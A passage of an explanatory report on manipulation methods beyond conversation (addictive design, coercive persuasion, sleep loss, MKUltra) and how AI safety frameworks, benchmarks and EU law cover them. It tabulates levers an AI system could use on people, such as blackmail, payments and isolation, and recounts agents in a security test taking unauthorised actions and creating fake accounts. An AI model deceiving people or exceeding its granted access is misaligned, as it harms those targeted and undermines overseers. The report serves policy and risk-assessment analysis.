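The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants had volunteered for a study of screen time. The experiment also measured use of the apps as a whole, so it cannot show how much likes, notifications or endless scrolling contributed. The experiment is still good evidence that software can create a demand for itself that users would like to reduce. Habit matters for persuasion mainly because each time someone opens an app, the system has another chance to show them something.

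### Court cases over addictive design

In 2026, courts and regulators treated habit-forming features as a possible cause of harm. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes a 20-year-old Californian who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, rather than other users' posts. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for her depression and anxiety and assigned Meta 70% of the damages.

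Meta and Google replied that her difficulties had other causes, including abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress, not whether the platforms had created the problems. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

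A larger case ended without a verdict in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta will cap children's daily time on the platforms, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as like counts. A federal judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

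The European Commission has accused TikTok of similar failings but has not made a final decision. In February 2026, it said that infinite scroll "rewards" users with new content and could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November, it added that the app can lead people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos and told TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. TikTok disputes both sets of findings. It could be fined up to 6% of its annual revenue (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

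None of these cases shows how strongly a design affects people. The Los Angeles jury considered one woman's history, with no similar user of a plainer app for comparison. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts dispute the science behind such verdicts, and Turner and colleagues describe research on social media and wellbeing as inconclusive. Meta's changes could eventually provide better evidence if the company introduced them at different times for randomly chosen groups of teenagers, so that researchers could measure the effect of each feature.

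### Isolation and coercive persuasion

Someone who finds an app hard to put down can still talk to friends who disagree with its messages, but a prisoner may have no such contact. After the Korean War, many Americans feared that China had found a way to "brainwash" prisoners. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning soldiers in 1953, then studied American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), he argued that the prisons had used familiar social pressures on people who could not leave, rather than any mysterious technique.

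Schein described the process in three stages:

- In unfreezing, the captors undermine the prisoner's existing beliefs and sense of identity. They cut off contact with home, weaken trust between prisoners and demand confessions.
- In changing, the prisoner adopts a new way of seeing things, often from cellmates who already accept it.
- In refreezing, other people reward the new beliefs until they become stable.

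The final stage helps explain why most changes did not last. Prisoners who went home returned to people who supported their old beliefs. More than 4,000 American soldiers survived captivity in Korea, and only 21 refused to go home. US Army researchers judged that about 15% of the prisoners they studied had collaborated with their captors. Captivity therefore seems to have changed prisoners' behavior much more often than their beliefs, and some of the collaborators probably just wanted better food or treatment.

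Groups that isolate people without locking them up have had limited success too. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied residential workshops run by the Unification Church, a religious movement often accused of brainwashing. About 90% of attendees did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years. The workshops could still have strongly affected a minority, but people chose to attend, so some of those who joined may already have been looking for such a group.

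### Sleep loss and false confessions

Police interrogations provide better evidence about exhaustion, since exonerations show that some people confessed to crimes they had not committed. False confessions contributed to more than a quarter of the US convictions that DNA evidence overturned, and to about 13% of the 3,608 recorded exonerations, according to *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* cites an analysis of proven false confessions, which found that lengthy interrogations were very common and averaged 16 hours. Between 5 and 6 in the morning, after 11 hours of questioning, a US sailor named Danial Williams falsely confessed to a murder.

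These cases cannot show how much of the effect came from tiredness. *False Confessions*, a review of the research, lists isolation, lies about the evidence and refusal to accept denials among interrogators' tactics. *European exonerations* notes that young people and people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness are also overrepresented among those who falsely confess.

Steven Frenda and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of sleep deprivation on its own in an experiment with 88 people. Participants did computer tasks over several visits, with repeated warnings that pressing the Escape key would destroy data. On the last visit, half slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a summary of their visits that included a false claim that they had pressed the key.

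| Group | Signed at the first request | Signed after a second request |
|---|---|---|
| Slept | 18% | 39% |
| Stayed awake | 50% | 68% |

The first request produced a difference of 32 percentage points, a very large effect. Participants were almost three times as likely to sign after a night without sleep (50% versus 18%). Their odds of signing were 4.5 times as high, which is probably why *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* describes tired people as five times more likely to sign. The accusation was minor and carried no punishment, so participants had much less reason to resist than people accused of murder. Some may also have signed without reading carefully or thought that they had pressed the key by accident.

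Shorter sleep loss can matter as well. *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) tested how often people included misleading information in their memories of an event. Young adults did this more after a night without sleep. They and a group of teenagers also did it more after a week of only five hours in bed each night, which is much closer to some people's ordinary lives.

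A common explanation is that self-control uses a limited mental resource, which a long interrogation drains. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* applies this theory to suspects, but the theory is in doubt. A 2016 replication with more than 2,000 people in 23 laboratories found almost no loss of self-control after a short demanding task. This result makes it less plausible that an app could weaken someone's judgement just by giving them many small decisions to make. It does not undermine the findings on sleep, because a night awake is far more severe than a few minutes of effort.

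### MKUltra

Fear of brainwashing led the CIA to look for methods of its own. From 1953 until the early 1970s, its MKUltra programme funded research on drugs, hypnosis, electric shocks and sensory deprivation, partly to find ways to make people talk or to control their behaviour. Some researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron subjected patients to weeks of drug-induced sleep, intensive electroshock and recorded messages played over and over.

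MKUltra did great harm without producing a reliable way to control people. Some of Cameron's patients lost years of memories, but he failed to give them new beliefs or personalities. Drugs could make people confused, frightened or talkative, but could not reliably make them carry out a particular plan. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, later said he did not think the work had been effective.

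The evidence is incomplete, because in 1973 the CIA's director ordered most of the MKUltra records destroyed. The agency might have hidden a success as well as its crimes. But after 2001, CIA interrogators relied on old methods such as sleep deprivation and waterboarding, which would be strange if the agency had known a better one. MKUltra's failure shows that drugs, money and physical power over people were not enough to control them, but it does not prove that control is impossible, because much of the research was badly designed.

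### What an AI system could do without custody

Software can reach a person only through their devices, other people and the services they use. The table separates what software could plausibly do through these channels from what would require physical control.

| Method | Possible without custody | Requires physical control |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Offering and sending money, if the system has funds | Nothing |
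| Blackmail | Threatening to reveal information | Nothing |
| Habit-forming rewards | Varying rewards and timing notifications | Nothing, as long as the person keeps using the device |
| Isolation | Filtering messages and taking up time that people would spend with others | Preventing visits and escape |
| Sleep loss | Delaying sleep or interrupting it with alerts | Keeping an unwilling person awake all night |
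| Coercive persuasion | Supplying propaganda and rewarding agreement | Stopping the person from leaving |
| Drugs | Encouraging someone to take them | Giving them by force |

The effects are usually milder without custody. In a trial with 38 people, Jing-wen He and colleagues (2020) found that avoiding phones before bedtime for four weeks added about 18 minutes of sleep a night. That is much less than a whole night's sleep, although small losses can add up. The evidence on isolation is similar. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, the participants spent more time with friends and family, but ordinary Facebook users were hardly cut off from other people.

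An AI system could have much stronger effects if it worked for an institution that already holds people in custody, such as a prison. The camps that Schein studied needed interrogators, informers and people to read the mail. AI could do some of that work for thousands of prisoners at once, for instance by reading every letter and deciding which ones to deliver. An AI agent acting alone could try to hire people for physical tasks, but holding someone captive is a serious crime, and most workers would have good reason to refuse.

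## What current safety frameworks, laws and tests cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in a new model and what they will do if they find one. A company mainly tests for the risks it has defined, so a narrow definition of manipulation can leave out most methods that don't use conversation. Some of the European Union's definitions are broader.

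### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, meaning capabilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its current wording comes from version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, which was still the latest version the company listed in late July.

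A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and if this could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

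The framework's glossary does not define "interactions". The term clearly covers chatting with a model, but it may not cover reading an article the model wrote or choosing from a list it ranked. A feed that adapts to every swipe could count either way. The company describes the general risk more broadly, as misuse of a model's manipulative capabilities that could reasonably cause large-scale harm. A network of fake accounts fits that description more easily than it fits the threshold.

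The threshold is also in the framework's section on misuse, which covers people who use a model to cause harm. If a feed shifts opinions only because its developers optimised it for viewing time, nobody is misusing it. The thresholds in a separate section on misalignment concern a model's ability to evade oversight and to speed up AI research. They do not mention influencing people, although a model might evade oversight that way.

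If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind must show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and society to have some defences. For weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation, it also has lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

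### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2026) presented the evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues in March 2026 as part of the same effort as the threshold. The evaluation consists of nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with separate studies on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. It had 10,101 participants, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

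Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of these conditions:

- Cards: participants turned over a set of information cards and did not use the model.
- Non-explicit steering: participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent information.
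- Explicit steering: participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it.

| Topic | Opinion | Action without payment | Action with their own bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate to a campaign group |
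| Finance | How to divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to speak to a financial adviser | Invest in the chosen split |
| Health | Which of two food supplements is better | Ask to speak to a health adviser | Pay for a short trial |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards. But participants believed their bonus was at stake, so the study measured more than stated intentions.

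Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy by counting how many people took each action and how many changed their opinion. People who started out neutral or on the model's side counted as having changed their opinion if it became stronger, while those who started on the other side had to cross the midpoint of the scale.

The researchers measured propensity as the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another language model identified the cues, after the researchers had compared its judgements with human ones. The study has propensity figures only for the public policy chats, not for finance or health.

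### What the evaluation found

The table shows where the chats and the cards produced significantly different results, with the data from all three countries combined.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion became stronger | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards, and explicit steering worked best | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
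| Opinion changed sides | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | Only explicit steering beat the cards |
| Action without payment | Both chats beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Action with their own bonus | No significant difference | Both chats beat the cards | No significant difference |

In the public policy chats, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two versions were about equally persuasive.

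Some cues may make a model less persuasive. People changed their opinions less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

Results also differed between countries for every outcome. In public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act than British or American ones, even though fewer of them became more convinced. This is another reason to measure behaviour separately from belief. The country comparisons pooled the conditions, so they do not show whether the effect of chat relative to the cards differed by country.

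### Why the choice of control matters

The cards were a form of one-way persuasion. In the finance studies, participants saw three cards praising one fund and three criticising the other. In the health studies, they saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three unfavourable reviews of the other. The results therefore show what a chat adds to one-sided cards, not the full effect of the chat or the cards.

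Akbulut and colleagues report each effect as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who change their opinion divided by the number who do not, and the ratio compares the odds after a chat with the odds after the cards. Suppose that 10 in 100 people would change their opinion after reading neutral information, 20 after one-sided cards and 30 after a chat:

| Comparison | Calculation | Odds ratio |
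|---|---|---|
| Chat compared with one-sided cards | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 1.7 |
| Chat compared with neutral information | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 3.9 |
| One-sided cards compared with neutral information | (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 2.3 |

The evaluation had no neutral group, so it can estimate only how well the chat worked compared with the cards. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the two worked equally well, but both might still have changed many people's minds.

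The results for health may be weak partly because the health cards were unusually effective. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the focus group reviews on these cards more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because of its safeguards.

The difference between chat and cards may not come entirely from dialogue, because a chat can also supply more detail than six cards and hold people's attention for longer. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a conversation with a written message from the same model, which is closer to a test of dialogue itself, although the message was still shorter than the conversation.

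Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text conversations between one person and one model. They did not test sound or video, influence on groups, personalised subliminal techniques, or the use of a model to produce material for influence campaigns. The last omission matters because the threshold concerns misuse, and operators in the campaigns OpenAI has reported mostly used models to write posts, articles and internal reports.

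### How OpenAI has treated persuasion

OpenAI once tracked persuasion by both static and interactive content, under the first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023). When it tested GPT-4o's voice in 2024 on more than 3,800 people, AI-generated audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans, and spoken conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with humans.

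In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the risks it tracks most closely to those that meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
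- The harm would be new, in the sense that existing tools could not cause it on the same scale or at the same cost.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not assess it against each one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as records of where online content came from. OpenAI also did not make persuasion one of the framework's "research categories", which are for risks that need more study. One of those categories, long-range autonomy, does include a model's ability to trick people, though only when a larger plan such as a cyberattack requires it.

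According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company replaced its persuasion category with restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and reliance on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. None of these requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories, while some critics highlighted the removal of persuasion.

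In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The document puts manipulation back on the list of risks and defines it as strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike Google DeepMind's threshold, this definition does not depend on interactions with a model, so it could cover fake accounts, articles and cloned voices.

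However, OpenAI has not set any capability levels for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. OpenAI's definition of manipulation is broader than the scope of Google DeepMind's detailed test, but OpenAI has not published a test of its own. For many of the risks, it considers monitoring after release a better response than testing beforehand. Monitoring can detect operators who use OpenAI's services, but it cannot measure a new model's influence before release.

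Some threats fall under OpenAI's category for loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would amount to extortion or theft if a human did it. The category would cover blackmail by an AI agent acting alone, but might not cover a criminal using the same agent for blackmail.

OpenAI revised its safety rules again later in 2026, mainly because of risks other than persuasion. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers containing models during research, monitoring their use inside the company and preventing misuse after release, but has no section specifically about persuasion. OpenAI has also changed its Model Spec, although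 Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

### Anthropic and other developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, in which Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but thought the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so this may no longer be its position. When it announced a separate framework for complying with California's law in December 2025, it listed the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation.

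Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork F1.5 report defines persuasion risk as influence "through dialogue", which excludes nearly every technique described in the earlier sections. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI also exclude incentives and non-communicative influence, because these need different methods.

### Existing benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers can run on many models. Akbulut and colleagues review six that are relevant to manipulation:

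| Benchmark | What it examines |
|---|---|
| BeHonest | Dishonest answers |
| MACHIAVELLI | Deception, manipulation and power-seeking in text-based games |
| DarkBench | Manipulative patterns in chatbot replies, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking |
| DeceptionBench | Deceptive reasoning on topics such as health and economics |
| OpenDeception | Deception in conversations between AI agents, some of which play the users |
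| PersuSafety | Whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks |

These benchmarks measure propensity but can't measure efficacy, because they involve no real people whose opinions or behaviour could change. Simulated users may also distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people.

DarkBench's name and some of its categories come from interface design, but it tests what a chatbot writes. A model could do well on it and still produce a web page with a hidden cancel button. Chen and colleagues tested AI-generated shop pages for this kind of design.

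### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, which helps explain why OpenAI's governance framework includes that risk.

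The Code defines the risk as strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Exchanges with several turns and influence that people cannot easily detect are listed as particular concerns, but neither is required. A deceptive article sent to millions of voters could therefore count, as could a single cloned-voice message to a central banker.

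Defaults and open bribes are harder to fit into this definition. A pre-ticked box distorts behaviour without necessarily deceiving or targeting anyone, so whether it counts depends on how broadly one defines persuasion. The Code also covers only providers of large general-purpose models, so a video platform that ranks clips with a smaller, specialised model has no duties under it.

Under the Code, signatories should define measurable risk levels for each of the four risks. OpenAI has not published any for manipulation, but its governance framework is only a public summary of the safety document it keeps under the Code, and the full document may include them.

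### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, and has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems of any size, and both the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. Its main ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
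- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has a similar condition about harm but does not require a hidden or deceptive technique.

None of these conditions mentions conversation. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give examples that include images shown too briefly to notice, background sounds that alter people's mood, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. They also count some ways of misdirecting attention as subliminal, a broader use of the term than is usual in psychology. The guidelines are not legally binding, and courts could interpret the law differently.

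The guidelines also say that the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. In principle, Article 5 can therefore cover a recommender that learned to exploit its users, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold concerns deliberate misuse. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, and the AI Act specifies that ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

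### What the significant-harm condition leaves out

The AI Act describes significant harm mainly in terms of physical and psychological health and financial interests. The Commission's guidelines add that judging whether harm is significant also depends on its severity, scale and duration, and on the victims' vulnerability. Article 5 does not prohibit manipulation that damages someone's autonomy without harming their health or finances.

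Akbulut and colleagues deliberately used a lower standard than significant harm in their evaluation, because researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm and so could not test for it alone with human subjects. They also note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Suppose an app uses a deceptive design to sell a £2 monthly extra to a million people who did not want it. Each person loses £24 a year, which is hardly significant, but together they lose £24 million. A regulator could argue that the scale makes the harm significant, though the law is unclear on this.

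Political influence is another difficult case because a biased ranking that changes someone's vote does not obviously damage their health or finances. The AI Act deals with this separately, by classing systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. They are legal but have to meet additional requirements. Because the rule covers only systems "intended" to have this influence, it probably excludes a feed that changes votes by accident.

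Proving that people would have decided otherwise is also difficult. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's dark pattern experiment, the mild design raised acceptance from 11% to 26%. This implies that about 15 of every 26 people who accepted would have refused a plain offer, but nobody can tell which 15. Such a trial could be good evidence in a court that accepts proof about a group, but would be much less useful in one that requires proof for each individual.

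### Coverage by method

The table shows how this wording might apply to the methods in earlier sections. Most entries are interpretations that no court or regulator has tested. Article 5 could apply to almost any of these methods if the system using it also deceived or manipulated people and caused significant harm.

| Method | Google DeepMind's threshold | EU Code of Practice | Other rules that may apply |
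|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults and dark patterns | Doubtful | Doubtful | Consumer law and the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Search rankings and feeds | Doubtful | Possible, if used for personalised targeting | Digital Services Act |
| Fake accounts | Possible, if they talk to people | Likely | OpenAI's governance framework |
| One-way messages and cloned voices | Doubtful | Likely, if the targets are numerous or powerful | Fraud law |
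| Writing suggestions | Possible | Possible, if the bias is strategic | None specific to them |
| Subliminal cues | Doubtful | Possible | Article 5 names them directly |
| Open payments | Unlikely | Doubtful | Bribery law |
| Threats | Doubtful | Doubtful | Extortion law and OpenAI's loss-of-control category |

Some of the strongest methods therefore fall mainly under laws that have little to do with AI safety. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, except where consumer or data protection law already applies. It also requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks that their recommender systems pose to elections and public debate, and the European Commission has used the Act against TikTok's feed. But the Act regulates services already in operation, and does not require AI developers to check before release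 whether a model can design a manipulative interface or learn to steer a feed.

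## Whether risk assessments must include these methods

AI developers mostly test for manipulation in conversation and leave other methods to consumer law, fraud law and platform regulation. The argument that their risk assessments should also cover those methods has five premises:

1. Some non-conversational methods measurably change what people believe or do.
2. AI systems have the access to use these methods, or companies are giving it to them.
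3. Results from chat tests do not predict how well the methods work.
4. The resulting harm could be severe.
5. Assessing the methods is worth the cost.

If all five are true of the same method, an assessment that omits that method can understate the risk, and a developer has good reason to correct it. Showing that reminder emails work and that hidden triggers would be dangerous is not enough if the emails are harmless and the triggers don't work. The argument may therefore hold for payments but not for subliminal cues.

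### Premise 1: some methods work

One objection to including these methods is that their effects are often small and publication bias makes them look larger. This objection is decisive for some methods. Independent teams that repeated experiments on passing cues found an average effect of almost exactly zero, and correcting for publication bias removed the average effect of nudges that only supply information.

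However, the premise requires only that some of these methods work. In randomised experiments, dark patterns more than doubled acceptance of a paid service, tiny payments made people work faster, and X's feed algorithm changed political opinions. The effect on X may have built up through the accounts people started following, so a test of single messages could miss an effect like it.

A method with a small effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. But this argument holds only if the effect is greater than zero. A method that might change the decisions of between 0% and 0.2% of 10 million people could affect anywhere from no one to 20,000 people.

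Ordinary trials are too small to narrow that range. To detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in a choice that about half of people make, researchers would need roughly 4 million people in each group. Only a large platform could run such a trial. If the argument for assessing a method depends on tiny effects in huge audiences, those effects may therefore remain unproven for a long time.

### Premise 2: AI systems have the access

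A language model can tick a box on a website or pay a bribe only after somebody connects it to the website or a bank account. A developer could therefore argue that the risk comes from whoever deploys the model, and the deployer should assess it.

This objection fails when the developer and the deployer are the same company. Google makes the Gemini models and runs a search engine, and Meta makes AI models and runs Facebook and Instagram. The objection is partly right for developers that sell access to a model, because they can't foresee every customer's website. But a deployer can't judge which permissions are safe without knowing what the model tends to do with them.

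The July 2026 incident at AISI illustrates the problem. AISI had given AI agents open internet access during a security test so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, including the attempt to win approval with fake accounts. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI had judged this level of access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

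The attempts failed, and AISI had switched off some safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products would behave this way. But it does show that an agent can use its access for a purpose that the people who granted it never considered. Outside parties can also limit access. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI improves, which could keep even a very persuasive system from reaching its targets.

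### Premise 3: chat tests do not predict the effects

A developer might reply that persuasion is partly a general skill. A model that argues well in a chat can probably write a good leaflet, and static messages have much of the effect of a conversation. A chat test may therefore be a reasonable rough guide to how persuasive a model's articles, posts and other written messages are.

Evidence from conversations with AI is a much poorer guide to methods that use no argument. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why these conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories by changing one feature at a time. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them and roughly halving the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Only instructing the AI to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect. Under that instruction, 5.7% of participants who had leaned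 towards a conspiracy theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in political conversations, where the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders. A chat test therefore largely measures how well a model supplies claims. Defaults and payments can influence people without any claims, so a model that did badly in the chat test could still be dangerous if it designed web pages or had money to spend.

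Chat results do not transfer reliably even to other chats. In the evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues, results on one subject did not predict results on another well. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

Some chat tests produce such high scores that they barely show whether one model is more dangerous than another, even in conversation. In an attitude reversal experiment in Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), six models had success rates between 82% and 99%, and two tied at 98.8%.

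The evidence for this premise is still indirect. A direct test would measure how well several models persuade people in chats and through other means, such as web pages. If the models ranked in the same order on both measures, developers could use the cheaper test for both kinds of persuasion.

### Premise 4: the harm could be severe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes harms from manipulation ranging from the exploitation of individuals to a general loss of public trust in information. Manipulation can cause severe harm when one victim has valuable access, like the Arup employee who transferred about $25 million, or when the method reaches millions of people. Listing possible harms does not show that they are likely, though, and critics give reasons to expect AI to add less harm than it first appears to.

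One reason is counter-persuasion, since two rival campaigns with equally good AI may cancel each other out. Suppose each campaign moves the people it reaches 3 points toward its side. If every voter hears both, opinion doesn't change. If half the voters hear only one campaign and half hear only the other, the average still doesn't change, but the two halves end up 6 points further apart. Counter-persuasion could therefore protect an election result while leaving public debate more divided.

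Equal access to AI does not guarantee a fair contest. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company supplying both sides could decide which positions its model will argue for. They also suggest, more hopefully, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

Accurate claims may not have much of an advantage in such a contest. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Better defences might help. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, describes a 2026 study in which a chatbot prepared people to resist misleading messages better than reading or writing exercises did.

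Many non-conversational methods face no counter-persuasion. A political party can answer a rival's advertisement, but nobody argues against a pre-ticked box, and someone deceived by a cloned voice may not hear from anyone else before sending money. The possibility of counter-persuasion is therefore a serious objection to including political messages and fake accounts in risk assessments, but a weak one to including defaults, bribes and impersonation.

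### Whether AI adds anything new

People set defaults, paid bribes and invented supporters long before generative AI. A pre-ticked box works equally well whether a designer or a model put it there. A risk assessment that counts only uplift, the harm that AI adds, leaves out much of the harm from these methods because it would happen without AI.

AI can add harm without making any single attempt at persuasion more effective. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) calculates risk by multiplying how often a dangerous decision arises, how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. A similar calculation works for fraud. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year and one in 1,000 succeeds, there will be 10 victims. If AI lets them make a million attempts that are each half as likely to succeed, there will be 500.

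Producing more messages does not help if nobody pays attention to them, as operators of fake accounts have found. It helps most when each message reaches its target directly, as an email or phone call does.

For interfaces, the comparison with human designers is missing. Chen and colleagues found deceptive designs in more than half of the shop components that models generated, but to establish uplift, an assessor would also need to know how often human designers produce them when given the same instructions. If the rates were similar, AI could still add harm by producing many more pages or by adapting each page to its user.

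The uplift objection is strongest for large companies and governments, which can already afford designers, advertising agencies and bribes. It is weaker for a small group that could not afford them.

### Premise 5: assessment is worth its cost

The law already covers many of these methods, including dark patterns and bribery. A shop that could be fined for hiding its cancel button has a reason to check any page an AI system writes, whether or not the developer has tested the system for this behavior.

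But a law against a harm does not show whether a new model makes that harm more likely. Courts and regulators usually act after someone complains, whereas a developer must decide beforehand whether to release the model. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a definition based only on harmful outcomes is unsuitable for pre-release tests, because at that stage evaluators can observe the model's behaviour more reliably than its consequences. Law is also a weak safeguard when the offender is anonymous and abroad, or when a system learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

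A law that already covers a persuasion method is a good reason to leave that method out of a risk assessment if someone is checking for the harm and can stop it. This is often true of ordinary advertising, but much less true of slanted writing suggestions, which no law specifically addresses.

A wide scope could also make an assessment unmanageable. Akbulut and colleagues used nine studies and 10,101 participants to test one model in text chats. Testing eight other methods to the same standard would take 72 studies and about 81,000 participants. Eight methods can be used alone or in combination in 255 ways, and testing them all would take 2,295 studies for every new model.

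No developer could run a large human trial of every method, but not every method needs one. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed only four designers to measure propensity. Levy and colleagues suggest that if safeguards are cheap, developers may do better to introduce them widely than to measure each risk precisely. A spending limit, for example, makes large bribes harder however well the agent negotiates.

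### The case against individual hyper-persuasion

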